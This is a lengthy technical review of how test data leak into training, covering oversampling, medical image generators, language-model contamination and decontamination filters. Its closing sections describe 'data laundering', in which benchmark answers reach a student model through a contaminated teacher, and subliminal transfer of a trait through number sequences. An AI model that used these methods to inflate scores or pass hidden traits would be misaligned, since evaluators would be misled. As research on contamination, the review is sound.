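Leaked information accounts for only part of the 26 points, because oversampling before the split also balances the test set, and F1 rises when the rare class becomes more common. In Roy's averages, when the data were split before oversampling, the classifiers caught about 60% of the customers who left and wrongly flagged about 17% of those who stayed. A classifier with those rates has an F1 of about 0.58 on the original mix of customers and 0.68 on a balanced one, so as a rough estimate, the change in the test set explains 10 of the 26 points. Balancing the test set should also have lowered accuracy to about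 71%, but accuracy rose to 84%, which the balancing can't explain.

The same calculation explains why some classifiers gained much more than others. Logistic regression gained 15 points of F1, about 14 of them from the balanced test set. This model separates the classes with a single flat boundary, so it can't bend that boundary around a few synthetic customers. A neural network can bend its boundary this way. It gained 30 points, only about 10 of them from the balanced test set.

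Roy found the same contrast between SMOTE and class weighting in data on Iranian telephone customers and on bank customers. Roy did not try to reproduce the 99.01% accuracy in the best-known paper on the Iranian dataset, and the audit does not explain it. That paper used a version of SMOTE that also deletes examples whose labels differ from those of their neighbours. Doing this before the split would remove difficult cases from the test set as well.

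### Image generators that copy patients

In imaging, the simplest version of the mistake is to make altered copies of each scan before dividing the data, so that versions of the same scan can end up in both the training and test sets. *Conventional machine learning and deep learning in Alzheimer's disease diagnosis using neuroimaging* calls this a "late split". It requires no generative model, but image generators can cause a less obvious form of the same problem. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from real images, then creates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. If the real images include test patients' scans, either type can pass on information about those patients by copying the scans or learning their statistics.

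Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, measured how often these models copy their training images. They trained latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed form of each image, on four collections: CT scans of heart arteries, knee MRI, brain MRI and X-rays. They generated as many synthetic images as there were training images. To find copies, they used a separate network that gives similar codes to altered versions of the same image, such as flipped or rotated ones. They set the similarity threshold for a copy so that only 5% of training images had a match that close among real images outside the training set.

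On average across seven models, 37.2% of the training images were copied, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies. Copying was most common for the heart scans, which had only 242 training examples; 83% and 92% of the two models' outputs were copies. For the X-rays, which had 10,000 training images, 54.5% of the outputs were copies.

False alarms account for only a small part of these results. When Dar and colleagues applied the method to real images that the generators had not trained on, it flagged 2.2% of the brain scans and 5.9% of the X-rays. Among the images used in training, it flagged 25% to 31% of the brain scans and 33% of the X-rays. Two experts also looked at 50 supposed X-ray copies, and each judged 44 to be actual copies. Most differed slightly from the original, such as by missing blood vessels, but these differences would matter little to a classifier that recognises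 a patient by overall anatomy.

Copying depends heavily on how developers train the generator. Randomly flipping and rotating the training images reduced the share of memorised X-rays from 33% to 6%. Longer training increased memorisation. Enlarging the dataset from 5,000 to 20,000 X-rays lowered the share that the model memorised but raised the number from about 2,700 to about 3,500. One GAN produced reasonably good X-rays with almost no copies.

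Dar and colleagues studied privacy and did not test whether copies inflate a classifier's score. But a generator fitted before the split is as likely to copy future test patients as any others. At the average rate, more than a third of the test patients would have a copy in a synthetic dataset as large as the original. A copy also needs the right diagnosis to help a classifier. The models in their study produced unlabeled images, but a developer who generates images of healthy and diseased patients separately would know each copy's diagnosis.

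Information about individual images can also persist in a classifier that trains only on synthetic ones. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) examined a method that adapts Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to a private dataset and then replaces every private image with a synthetic version. An attack on the resulting classifier identified 12.65% of the private images it targeted, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This method makes leakage especially likely because it creates each synthetic image from a private one and keeps the original label. The attack shows that the classifier's behaviour depends on particular images, but it does not measure how much they would raise its test score.

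### What a generator learns without copying

A generator can learn from test patients without copying any of them. A simple generator might calculate the average head shape of children with a certain condition, find the main ways in which their heads differ, and produce random variations. If there are 20 such children, each one moves the average by a twentieth of the distance between that child and the average of the other 19. The effect is therefore largest for rare conditions, for which developers also most want synthetic data. *Impact of data synthesis strategies for the classification of craniosynostosis*, a study of premature fusion of the skull bones, compared two such statistical generators with a GAN and, for this reason, fitted all three without the evaluation patients.

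A dataset's statistics can greatly affect test scores even when they contain no one's anatomy. In *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI*, Fernandez, Pinaya and colleagues (2024) built a generator that first produces a map of brain tissues and then turns it into a scan, taking the brightness and contrast from a separate "style" image. They used the synthetic scans to train networks that outline each tissue, and scored the networks by the Dice coefficient, which ranges from 0 (no overlap with the correct outline) to 1 (a perfect match).

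One test used a type of MRI called FLAIR from the OASIS collection. A network trained on real scans of another type, from another collection, scored 0.01 for the brainstem and 0.06 for deep grey matter. A network trained on synthetic scans in the OASIS style scored 0.84 and 0.63. Both networks work on flat slices, but networks that work on whole volumes improved by similar amounts.

Fernandez and colleagues openly used the target dataset's style to adapt the networks to it. A hospital that wants a network for its own scanner could reasonably do the same. The results would be misleading only if they were used as evidence that the network works on scans from an unfamiliar source. Most generators, however, encode style and anatomy in the same parameters, so a developer who fits a generator to the whole dataset cannot choose to pass on only the style.

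### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared classifiers trained with the same image generator fitted before and after the split, so the size of this leakage can only be inferred. If a generator often copies real images and labels the copies correctly, the effect could be similar to that of a slice-level split, which raised some scores by tens of points. A GAN that makes no copies and learns from thousands of patients might have almost no effect. The SMOTE results don't show how large the effect would be, because each SMOTE example depends on only two real ones, while an image generator's output depends to some degree on all the images it was fitted to.

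A good experiment would keep the test patients fixed and fit two generators to groups of equal size, only one of which includes the test patients. Researchers have tended to take precautions against the risk instead of running such an experiment. The GAN in *Histopathological Assessment of Myocardial Ischemia-Reperfusion Injury Using Transformer-Based Artificial Intelligence* was trained only on images from the training set, and *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends splitting the patients before fitting a generator.

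The closest evidence against a large effect comes from tabular data rather than images. In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) studied the case where only synthetic data are available for both training and testing. They fitted 20 GANs on the same real training data, from different random starting points, and generated a synthetic dataset with each. They then trained a classifier on part of one synthetic dataset and tested it separately on the rest of that dataset, on data from the other GANs, and on real data that had not been used to fit any of the GANs.

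Averaged over five datasets, the score on the real data was 0.738. Testing on the same GAN's output gave 0.841, about 10 points too high, because the classifier had learned that GAN's particular errors and the synthetic test data contained them too. Testing on the other GANs' output gave 0.724, slightly below the real score. All the GANs had learned from the same real people, but this did not inflate the score. The researchers suggest that each GAN overfits in its own way, so learning one GAN's errors doesn't help a classifier on data from another.

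This result shows that sharing source data does not always inflate a score. It is weaker evidence about generators fitted before the split, because van Breugel and colleagues kept the real test data away from every GAN. Two opposing errors could also partly cancel out in the average, since shared source data may raise the score while differences between the GANs lower it. On a dataset of prostate cancer patients, testing on the other GANs' output gave 0.769 and testing on real data gave 0.711, but the results varied too much between runs to conclude much from this difference.

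### Pretrained image generators

Splitting the data first does not help if the generator was trained on what the benchmark tests before the developer obtained the generator. *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models* (Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues, 2023) raised this concern about Stable Diffusion, which was trained on images from the internet. Researchers were using such models to help classifiers learn from only a few real photographs per class. If a benchmark tests whether a classifier can recognise boats, and the generator was trained on thousands of photographs of boats, the classifier benefits from those photographs too. Its improvement may then have little to do with the quality of the augmentation method.

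Trabucco and colleagues' own method, DA-Fusion, adds noise to a real training photograph and has Stable Diffusion remove it to produce a variation. They tested two ways to keep the model from using what it had already learned about the classes. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in an image, and a prompt such as "boat" shifts that prediction. The stronger of the two approaches retrains the model to shift its prediction in the opposite direction when it receives the class name, so that it can no longer generate a boat from that prompt. This takes about two hours per class on one graphics processor.

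The weaker defence leaves the model unchanged but keeps the class name out of the prompt. Under both defences, DA-Fusion replaces the name with an invented word and learns that word's meaning from the few real training photographs. The model may still recognise a boat in the photograph it is altering, so some of what it learned earlier can affect the new image.

On two benchmarks of everyday objects, DA-Fusion improved accuracy over ordinary flips and rotations by up to 10 points when the researchers only hid the class name, but by at most 5 points when they erased the classes from the model. After the erasure, an earlier method that used the class name in its prompts did about as well as flips and rotations, which suggests that its advantage had come from the generator's earlier training.

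The difference between 10 and 5 points measures that knowledge only roughly, because both figures are the largest gains observed and erasing a class may also make the generator worse in other ways. Trabucco and colleagues also checked accuracy on the evaluation images every 200 training steps and reported the highest value. This probably raised all the scores, but it affects comparisons between methods less because they applied the same rule to each.

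DA-Fusion also improved a classifier for drone photographs of leafy spurge, an invasive weed. Stable Diffusion could not produce such a photograph from the plant's name, and a search of internet images for one returned only close-ups of the species and its relatives. What Stable Diffusion had already learned about the class therefore can't explain the whole benefit of the method.

A generator's knowledge of what boats look like counts as item leakage only if the test photographs were among its training images. This knowledge is an advantage for someone who wants a good boat detector, but it is a problem when researchers claim that a method can learn a class from a handful of photographs. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) avoids the problem by training every generator from scratch on only the images that the classifier also receives. Under those conditions, traditional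 augmentation often matched or outperformed the synthetic images.

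## Language models that restate test questions in the data they write

A language model can put test content into synthetic data in three ways. It can reproduce test questions from its training data, rewrite seed data that includes test items, or independently generate a common exercise that is also in a benchmark. Only the first two involve copying, but the resulting data often look the same.

### Reciting training examples

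In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how much OLMo 2, a language model with public training data, recites that data. They prompted it with only the markers that open a user's turn in a conversation. These markers first appear in post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The model therefore tended to continue with text resembling a post-training example.

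To trace each output to its source, the researchers used embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. One output was an arithmetic problem with the same equation, answer and explanation as a training example, but with different wrong options. Its embedding similarity to the original was 0.99. A character-by-character comparison gave 0.70, well below the 0.9 at which an output usually counts as memorised. By a conservative estimate, character-by-character comparison would have missed at least nine-tenths of the training data they recovered.

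Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, also recited some of its training questions word for word. Reinforcement learning reinforces a model's successful answers to practice questions, but does not directly train it to reproduce the questions. Barbero and colleagues also trained a new model on about 930,000 extracted examples. It scored 78% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, compared with 74% for a model trained on the original data. But it did worse than that model on harder mathematics and on following instructions. They conclude that distillation partly trains the student on the teacher's training data.

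They were looking for training examples in general, not test items specifically, and their method requires control over the markers, which users of closed models normally lack. They also found that a model is more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones appeared earlier in training, so widely copied benchmarks are at particular risk. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for each HumanEval question and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99.

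Matton and colleagues also got a commercial model to recite HumanEval questions by cutting them off partway and asking it to continue. One question broke off where it asks the programmer to check something about a string. The model supplied the missing rule, that a "happy" string has at least three letters and any three consecutive letters are different, which nobody could guess from the visible part. The model had evidently memorised the question, but the test does not measure how often it would produce such questions when asked for new exercises.

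### Rewriting seeds

Developers now rewrite huge amounts of text, and Niklaus and colleagues mention one project, Nemotron-CC, that rephrased two trillion tokens of web text. Of their own prompts, the one that did best in the main comparison told a model to turn each web page into a math word problem with a step-by-step solution. If a page contained a benchmark question, the model could produce a new version of that question with its solution.

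Something similar happened in evol-instruct, a popular collection of about 110,000 programming tasks made by having language models rewrite existing tasks to be harder or more varied. Matton and colleagues looked up the closest evol-instruct task for each question in a sample from HumanEval. One of these questions asks for a function that returns *x* if *n* is prime and *y* otherwise. The evol-instruct version asks for the same function in wordier English and a different programming language, but keeps both of the original's worked examples, including the numbers 7, 34 and 12. Two authors are unlikely to choose those numbers independently, so the task must come from HumanEval, either because it was among the existing tasks or because a model recited it.

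### Reinventing common exercises

Coincidence is more plausible for short, generic questions. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) presents a benchmark for searching code written for a business-software platform. A language model wrote the training queries from public code, while the test questions came from programmers' websites. In one part of the benchmark, 46 test questions (8.7%) were identical to a training query. All of these questions, such as "Copy an array", had 12 words or fewer, and none had the same code as the matching training query.

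A generator can cover most of a test this way if the number of natural exercises is small. Suppose there are 5,000 short programming exercises that people commonly set, and a model writes 20,000 tasks by choosing among them at random. The chance that it never writes a particular exercise is

(1 − 1/5,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018,

so a benchmark of 164 such exercises would have about 161 counterparts in the training data. Real exercises are not equally common, so the rarer ones would be missing more often.

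These tasks meet the condition for clean synthetic data, as the ten thousand biology questions did, and the student would do just as well on a new set of common exercises. But the score is little evidence of how the student handles an unfamiliar problem, which many readers take a coding score to measure. Matton and colleagues point out that once training data cover most of a domain, it makes no difference whether a model memorises or generalises. The matches are also "phantom disclosures", which an auditor could mistake for leaks.

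### Early evidence

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) reported one of the first cases. It introduced phi-1, a small coding model from Microsoft whose last training stage used about 880,000 synthetic Python exercises. That stage raised its HumanEval score from 29% to 51%. A search for shared runs of 13 words flagged only four HumanEval questions, all false alarms. The researchers then compared embeddings and code structure, and found close matches for 71 to 116 of the 164 questions, depending on the threshold.

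With the strictest threshold, phi-1 solved 82% of the 71 questions with a match and 27% of the others. Much of that gap exists because the matched questions were easier. StarCoder, a larger model that had not trained on these exercises, solved 58% of them and 29% of the others. When the researchers removed the 42,500 closest exercises and retrained phi-1, its score fell to 75% on the matched questions and rose to 32% on the others, and its total stayed at 50.6%. Removing 354,000 exercises, or 40% of the set, lowered the total to 45.1%, still above StarCoder's 41.5%. Close matches therefore do not explain most of phi-1's score.

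A second check gives weaker support. A separate team wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the models' solutions. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, though the paper describes phi-1's result as significantly higher. In the same comparison, phi-1 led by 17 points on HumanEval. A smaller version of phi-1 beat StarCoder by 11 points on HumanEval but trailed it by 6 on the new problems. The two scales differ because GPT-4 gave partial credit and HumanEval does not, but the results suggest that part of phi-1's advantage was specific to exercises like those in HumanEval.

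Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, tested how much training on reworded test questions can raise a model's scores. They had a language model reword every question in three benchmarks, and try again whenever a search for shared runs of words still matched the new version to the original. They then fine-tuned models (trained them further) on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals. The scores of models with 13 billion parameters rose from 55% to 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, from 29% to 95% on GSM8K, and from 36% to 81% on HumanEval. At the time, GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval. Even training on HumanEval solutions translated from Python into C raised the Python score to 48%.

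The models trained on a reworded version of every test question, and did so 16 times for MMLU. This is far more exposure than accidental leakage would usually give. Yang and colleagues also did not test the models on new questions. The experiment shows that rewording preserves useful information about the answers, but it does not measure how much ordinary synthetic data inflates scores.

They also searched existing datasets, using GPT-4 to judge whether the closest training example was a rewording of the test question. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 tasks that an OpenAI model wrote using the Self-Instruct method, contained rewordings of 21 HumanEval questions, or 12.8% of the benchmark. Rewordings of 31 questions also appeared in a sample of 500,000 items from The Stack, a collection of ordinary public code. One of the matching CodeAlpaca tasks is to add the numbers from 1 to *n*. Any programming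 course might set that exercise, so the match could be a copy or a coincidence.

Matton and colleagues created a new test, Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), with 161 problems in the style of HumanEval. People with experience in competitive programming wrote the problems from scratch or took inspiration from textbooks that were not freely available online. Reviewers rejected about a third of the problems as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous. The researchers, who worked at Cohere, then added evol-instruct to the fine-tuning data of the company's Command R model. Its score rose by 9 points on HumanEval and by 2 on MBPP, another benchmark of basic Python tasks, but did not change on LBPP.

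They suggest that the synthetic tasks may cover the range of problems similar to those in HumanEval and MBPP, or that test questions may have leaked more directly, for example as worked examples in a generator's prompts. The copied numbers in evol-instruct prove that some questions leaked, but not that the leak caused the 9-point gain.

LBPP scores can't show which of the two readings is right, because LBPP is also harder. Its writers kept only problems that a strong in-house model failed to solve, and practice on easy exercises may not help with hard ones, whether or not anything leaked. The test is small too, so a score at Command R's level has a standard error of about 4 points, and the researchers could have missed a small gain.

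### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a larger body of training data and also measured the effect on test questions without duplicates. They define a semantic duplicate as a training item that teaches a model enough to solve the test item. Semantic duplicates include rewordings, the same task in another programming language, and more general tasks that contain the tested one.

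The researchers chose Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data. They took a random 1% of the pretraining text and all the post-training data, which consist of example answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and questions for reinforcement learning. They used embeddings to rank these texts by similarity to each test item. For MBPP and CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, a language model then judged up to 100 of the most similar texts from each of five datasets. A stronger model checked the pairs of text and test item that the first model had accepted.

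Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the 468 CodeForces problems. Close restatements or paraphrases in the same language made up less than a quarter of the MBPP duplicates and about a quarter of the CodeForces ones. The largest group, 43% for MBPP and 63% for CodeForces, was problems stated differently but solvable with the same algorithm.

At least some of these matches cannot be leaks. One match for an MBPP task about reversing the vowels in a string is a Java program dated 2018, three years before MBPP was released. Duplicates can also be wrong. A match for the task of calculating a sphere's volume is a line of C that gives the wrong result because C rounds 4/3 down to 1.

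Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates in a hand-labelled sample. The lower-bound claim is convincing for MBPP, where the most similar text was a duplicate for about 90% of tasks. For CodeForces, that share was only 28%, and the 76% figure depends on examining up to 500 texts per problem. If both judges wrongly accepted 1 in 500 unrelated texts, a problem with no duplicates would have a 63% chance of appearing to have one when 500 texts were examined. The hand-labelled sample of 190 pairs is too small to rule out such a low error rate. The second judge also accepted texts that gave a significant insight into a major part of the problem, a looser standard than the definition of a duplicate.

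### What standard filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran seven decontamination methods on the duplicates they had found. Several of the methods came from published reports on well-known models. The table shows the share of duplicate pairs that some of these methods removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 50 characters, used for GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Shared run of 13 words, used for GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
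| Full procedure used for Olmo 3 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Full procedure used for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Similarity of code embeddings | not tested | 0.2% |
| All seven methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters because the Olmo team had already decontaminated its data, which probably removed some of the duplicates that such methods catch. The rates are also low partly because the definition of a semantic duplicate includes different problems with the same algorithm, which filters that look for shared text are not designed to find. A filter that removed every semantic duplicate of MBPP would also delete a lot of ordinary programming practice.

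Developers still rely on matching text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a filter based on runs of 13 and 7 words, although the 13-word search had found only false alarms in phi-1's exercises. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach by an AI agent that was preparing a model for HumanEval. The agent discarded any training example that defined a function with one of about 70 names from the benchmark. This filter would have missed a rewritten task with a new function name.

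The search of Olmo 3's data also found exact copies of test questions. The reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported a score. The team has since fixed the error. Olmo 3's score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute this rise to the copied puzzles. Some of the rise could have come from the rest of the reinforcement learning, so 4.5 points is better read as a rough upper limit on how much the copies inflated the score at that stage.

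### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues divided each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or synthetic duplicates of one half. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning for the logic puzzles and for MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries. For MBPP, it wrote reworded tasks and alternative solutions. The researchers then tested the model on the original questions from both halves and on a control benchmark from a related field. For comparison, they also trained it on texts from the Olmo data that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates.

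The table gives accuracy in percent. Ranges cover different ways of making the duplicates or choosing the similar texts.

| Benchmark (control) | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | No fine-tuning | – | 66 | 28 |
| | Exact copies | 88 | 87 | 28 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 86–88 | 86–88 | 28–30 |
| | Similar texts | – | 65–69 | 25–27 |
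| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | No fine-tuning | – | 37 | 50 |
| | Exact copies | 48 | 43 | 50 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28–39 | 28–37 | 49–51 |
| | Similar texts | – | 23 | – |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | No fine-tuning | – | 46 | 55 |
| | Exact copies | 63 | 49 | 49 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55 | 54 | 67 |
| | Similar texts | – | 49 | 53 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so the model had learned how to solve this type of mystery rather than the answers to particular ones. Part of that skill came from the teacher, Opus 4.5, because using a weaker teacher reduced the gain by about 4 or 5 points. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one way of making them lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. These results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles, including many in the "unseen" half.

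Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that training on duplicates helps with the rest of the same benchmark but not with related ones. The control benchmarks are only weak evidence that related benchmarks don't improve. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective, so its reasoning might have improved without raising its score, and ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, not logic puzzles. HumanEval is the control most similar to its target, MBPP, and the score on it rose by 12 points after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP. The model seems to have learned something more general about programming from those duplicates.

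### The effect at a natural rate

The experiments on half a benchmark used little besides duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a more realistic mixture. They had found that about 40% of the 0.1% of texts most similar to an MBPP task were duplicates of it. That is 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each test item (0.4 × 0.001).

They applied this rate to MuSR, using 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and three models. In one version of the data, they replaced 500 examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. In another, they used four exact copies of each mystery instead. The table shows how many percentage points higher these models scored after ten passes through the data than models trained only on the ordinary examples.

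| Model | Semantic duplicates, seen half | Semantic duplicates, unseen half | Exact copies, seen half | Exact copies, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 | 23.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 | 38.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 | 37.7 | 11.7 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points, a statistically significant gain for all three models. Olmo 3 had not yet improved after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained on ordinary examples got worse.

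The gain on the seen half minus the gain on the unseen half is a rough measure of item leakage. This difference is 3 to 6 points for semantic duplicates and 23 to 32 points for exact copies, so rewriting the mysteries removed most of the benefit tied to particular test items. The gain on the unseen half is distribution leakage.

The 10 to 11 points are not an estimate of how much any published MuSR score is inflated. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched, and used the rate from MBPP, whose short tasks are unusually common. Because they duplicated 125 mysteries at once, murder mysteries also made up 5% of the fine-tuning data.

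The study also does not show how much synthetic data adds to the problem, because the researchers did not count duplicates separately in the human-written and model-written text that make up the Olmo data. They expect higher rates in the private data of companies that rephrase text on a large scale, but nobody outside those companies can check this.

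## Teachers that pass on test knowledge through unrelated data

A teacher that has trained on test items can raise a student's test score even if the student's training data contains no copied or reworded test items. That data can be questions on another subject, or even lists of numbers. Training on the test items slightly changes the teacher's answers to everything else, and a student that imitates those answers can pick up the change.

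### How one training example affects other outputs

A neural network uses the same parameters for every input, so training that changes its output for one input also shifts its outputs for others. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, give the example of an image classifier whose training set included a red parrot labelled "bird". Training on the parrot made the classifier slightly more likely to label other reddish pictures "bird". The researchers used the classifier's predictions on ten other pictures, only two of which showed birds, to infer whether the parrot had been in the training set. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

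Such shifts are easiest to pick up from soft labels, which give the teacher's probabilities for all possible answers, whereas a hard label gives only the chosen answer.

The arithmetic is clearest for a simple teacher with 1,600 parameters. It multiplies each of an input's 1,600 numbers by one parameter, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose it has memorised random yes-or-no labels for 2,400 inputs. A student that receives 1,920 of these labels learns nothing about the other 480, because the labels are random. If the student receives the teacher's totals instead, each total gives it a linear equation in the 1,600 unknown parameters. With 1,920 equations, the student can solve for every parameter, copy the teacher exactly and get the other 480 labels right. Totals for different inputs would work just as well, so the student's data need not resemble the memorised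 examples.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, confirmed this in simulations and then tested a language model, GPT-2. They had a teacher memorise 6,000 random number sequences, each assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes, so guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. They then trained students with the same architecture on the teacher's soft labels for some of the sequences and tested them on the rest. Students trained on 20% of the sequences classified 21% of the others correctly, and those trained on 80% classified 65% correctly.

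### Laundering a benchmark

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, used the same effect to inflate benchmark scores. They trained teachers on the test questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions, and of MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU. The students never trained on these questions. They trained on up to 25,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions, or RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The students minimised the loss

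L = (1 − α) × L_hard + α × L_soft.

L_hard measures how far the student's prediction is from the correct answer to the training question. L_soft measures how far the student's scores for the answer options are from the teacher's. The number α sets the teacher's share of the loss, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the student only imitates the teacher).

Small versions of two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, scored about the same as guessing (25% to 27%) on both benchmarks when trained without a teacher. The table shows accuracy in percent after training with a contaminated teacher.

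| Student | Teacher | GPQA, trained on MedMCQA | GPQA, trained on RACE | MMLU-Redux, trained on MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 2 layers | 73.9 | 69.2 | 62.3 |
| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 12 layers | 59.4 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GPT-2, 2 layers | GPT-2, 2 layers | 43.0 | 35.4 | 33.2 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | GPT-2, 12 layers | 50.3 | 41.1 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | 39.4 | 35.4 | 47.5 |
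| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | 35.9 | 32.3 | 40.5 |

The two-layer BERT scored close to OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models of the time, which scored 77.3%. A model that small cannot work out the answers to graduate-level science questions, so almost all of its 48-point gain must be inflation.

The Llama students gained much less, although their teacher had scored 100% on GPQA. Their true gains may be even smaller than the table suggests, because Llama models, unlike BERT, may already answer some of the questions correctly, and the paper gives no scores for the same models without a contaminated teacher. Of these students, the Llama models are the most similar to the models developers train today.

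Even a small α was enough to pass on test knowledge. With squared error as L_soft, the two-layer BERT scored 25.8% on GPQA at α = 0, 48.5% at α = 0.1, 68.2% at α = 0.5 and 74.7% at α = 1. With another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it scored 32.3% at α = 0.1 and 71.7% at α = 1. Each figure comes from a single run.

Mansurov and colleagues also corrupted the MedMCQA questions to test whether their content mattered. The BERT student still scored 56.6% on GPQA when every answer option was replaced with random characters, and 50.0% when all the options were identical, so it did not need to learn any medicine from the questions. The leaked knowledge also survived repeated distillation. In a chain of five students, each trained by the one before with α = 1, the last scored 72.2%.

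This experiment was close to a worst case. The teachers had trained on the test until they had nearly memorised it, and the students received the teachers' exact scores for every option. A developer who uses another company's model as a teacher often gets only the model's text, without these scores.

### Sampled text and number sequences

Two of the same researchers studied the question again with Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained teachers from two model families, Qwen and Gemma, on 448 GPQA questions that include all 198 in GPQA Diamond. The teachers then produced two kinds of training data, answers to 3,000 everyday questions from the Dolly collection and 3,000 continuations of number lists. No test question, option or answer letter appeared in either. For each kind, students trained either on the sampled text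 alone or on the teacher's probabilities for each token, which gives four channels in all.

The four students gained an average of 3.2 points on GPQA Diamond after training on sampled number sequences and 4.8 points after training on sampled Dolly answers. Some of this gain could come from further training of any kind, so the researchers repeated the experiment for the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, using a clean teacher that had not trained on the benchmark. They did the same for ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. The student started at 26.3% on GPQA and 50.0% on ARC.

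| Training data | GPQA, clean teacher | GPQA, benchmark-trained teacher | Extra correct answers out of 198 | ARC, clean teacher | ARC, benchmark-trained teacher | Extra correct answers out of 1,172 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, sampled text | 28.3% | 29.8% | 3 | 47.4% | 56.3% | 104 |
| Number sequences, probabilities | 28.3% | 29.3% | 2 | 52.0% | 55.5% | 41 |
| Dolly answers, sampled text | 26.3% | 31.3% | 10 | 49.2% | 57.3% | 94 |
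| Dolly answers, probabilities | 25.8% | 29.8% | 8 | 49.0% | 56.7% | 90 |

The GPQA results are weak evidence. With sampled number sequences, the contaminated teacher's advantage is 1.52 points, or 3 questions. If the two students' successes were unrelated, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 9 questions. With sampled Dolly answers, the advantage is 5.05 points, or 10 questions, which is barely larger. Two students that start from the same model tend to get the same questions right, which makes chance differences smaller, so the 10-question advantage could be real. The paper does not report how much their answers overlapped. All four differences favor the contaminated teacher, but each comes from a single run, and all share the same student model, contaminated teacher and small test.

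The Gemma-4B student trained on Dolly answers had the largest GPQA gain, 13 questions. It had no clean-teacher control, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the test items.

The ARC advantages for Qwen3-0.6B are too large to be due to chance in which questions were in the test. They are not item leakage, because the ARC teachers trained only on the benchmark's official training questions and the students took the separate test. The students therefore gained skill at the task from the number sequences. Some of this may have been skill at the format, since the teacher practised choosing a letter in the same template that the test used.

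On ARC, the scores of the Gemma students, which are larger than the Qwen ones, changed by less than a point. The researchers suggest that these students had little room to improve. That fits Gemma-4B, which started at 89.4%, better than Gemma-2B, which started at 77.8%. A simpler explanation is that the Gemma teacher had nothing new to pass on, because it scored 88.6% after training on ARC, down from 89.4% before.

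### Subliminal learning

The number-sequence method comes from Cloud and colleagues, who in 2025 coined the term "subliminal learning" for the transfer of a trait through unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any output that contains anything else. A student trains on the remaining numbers, without the prompt about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats more often than it did before training.

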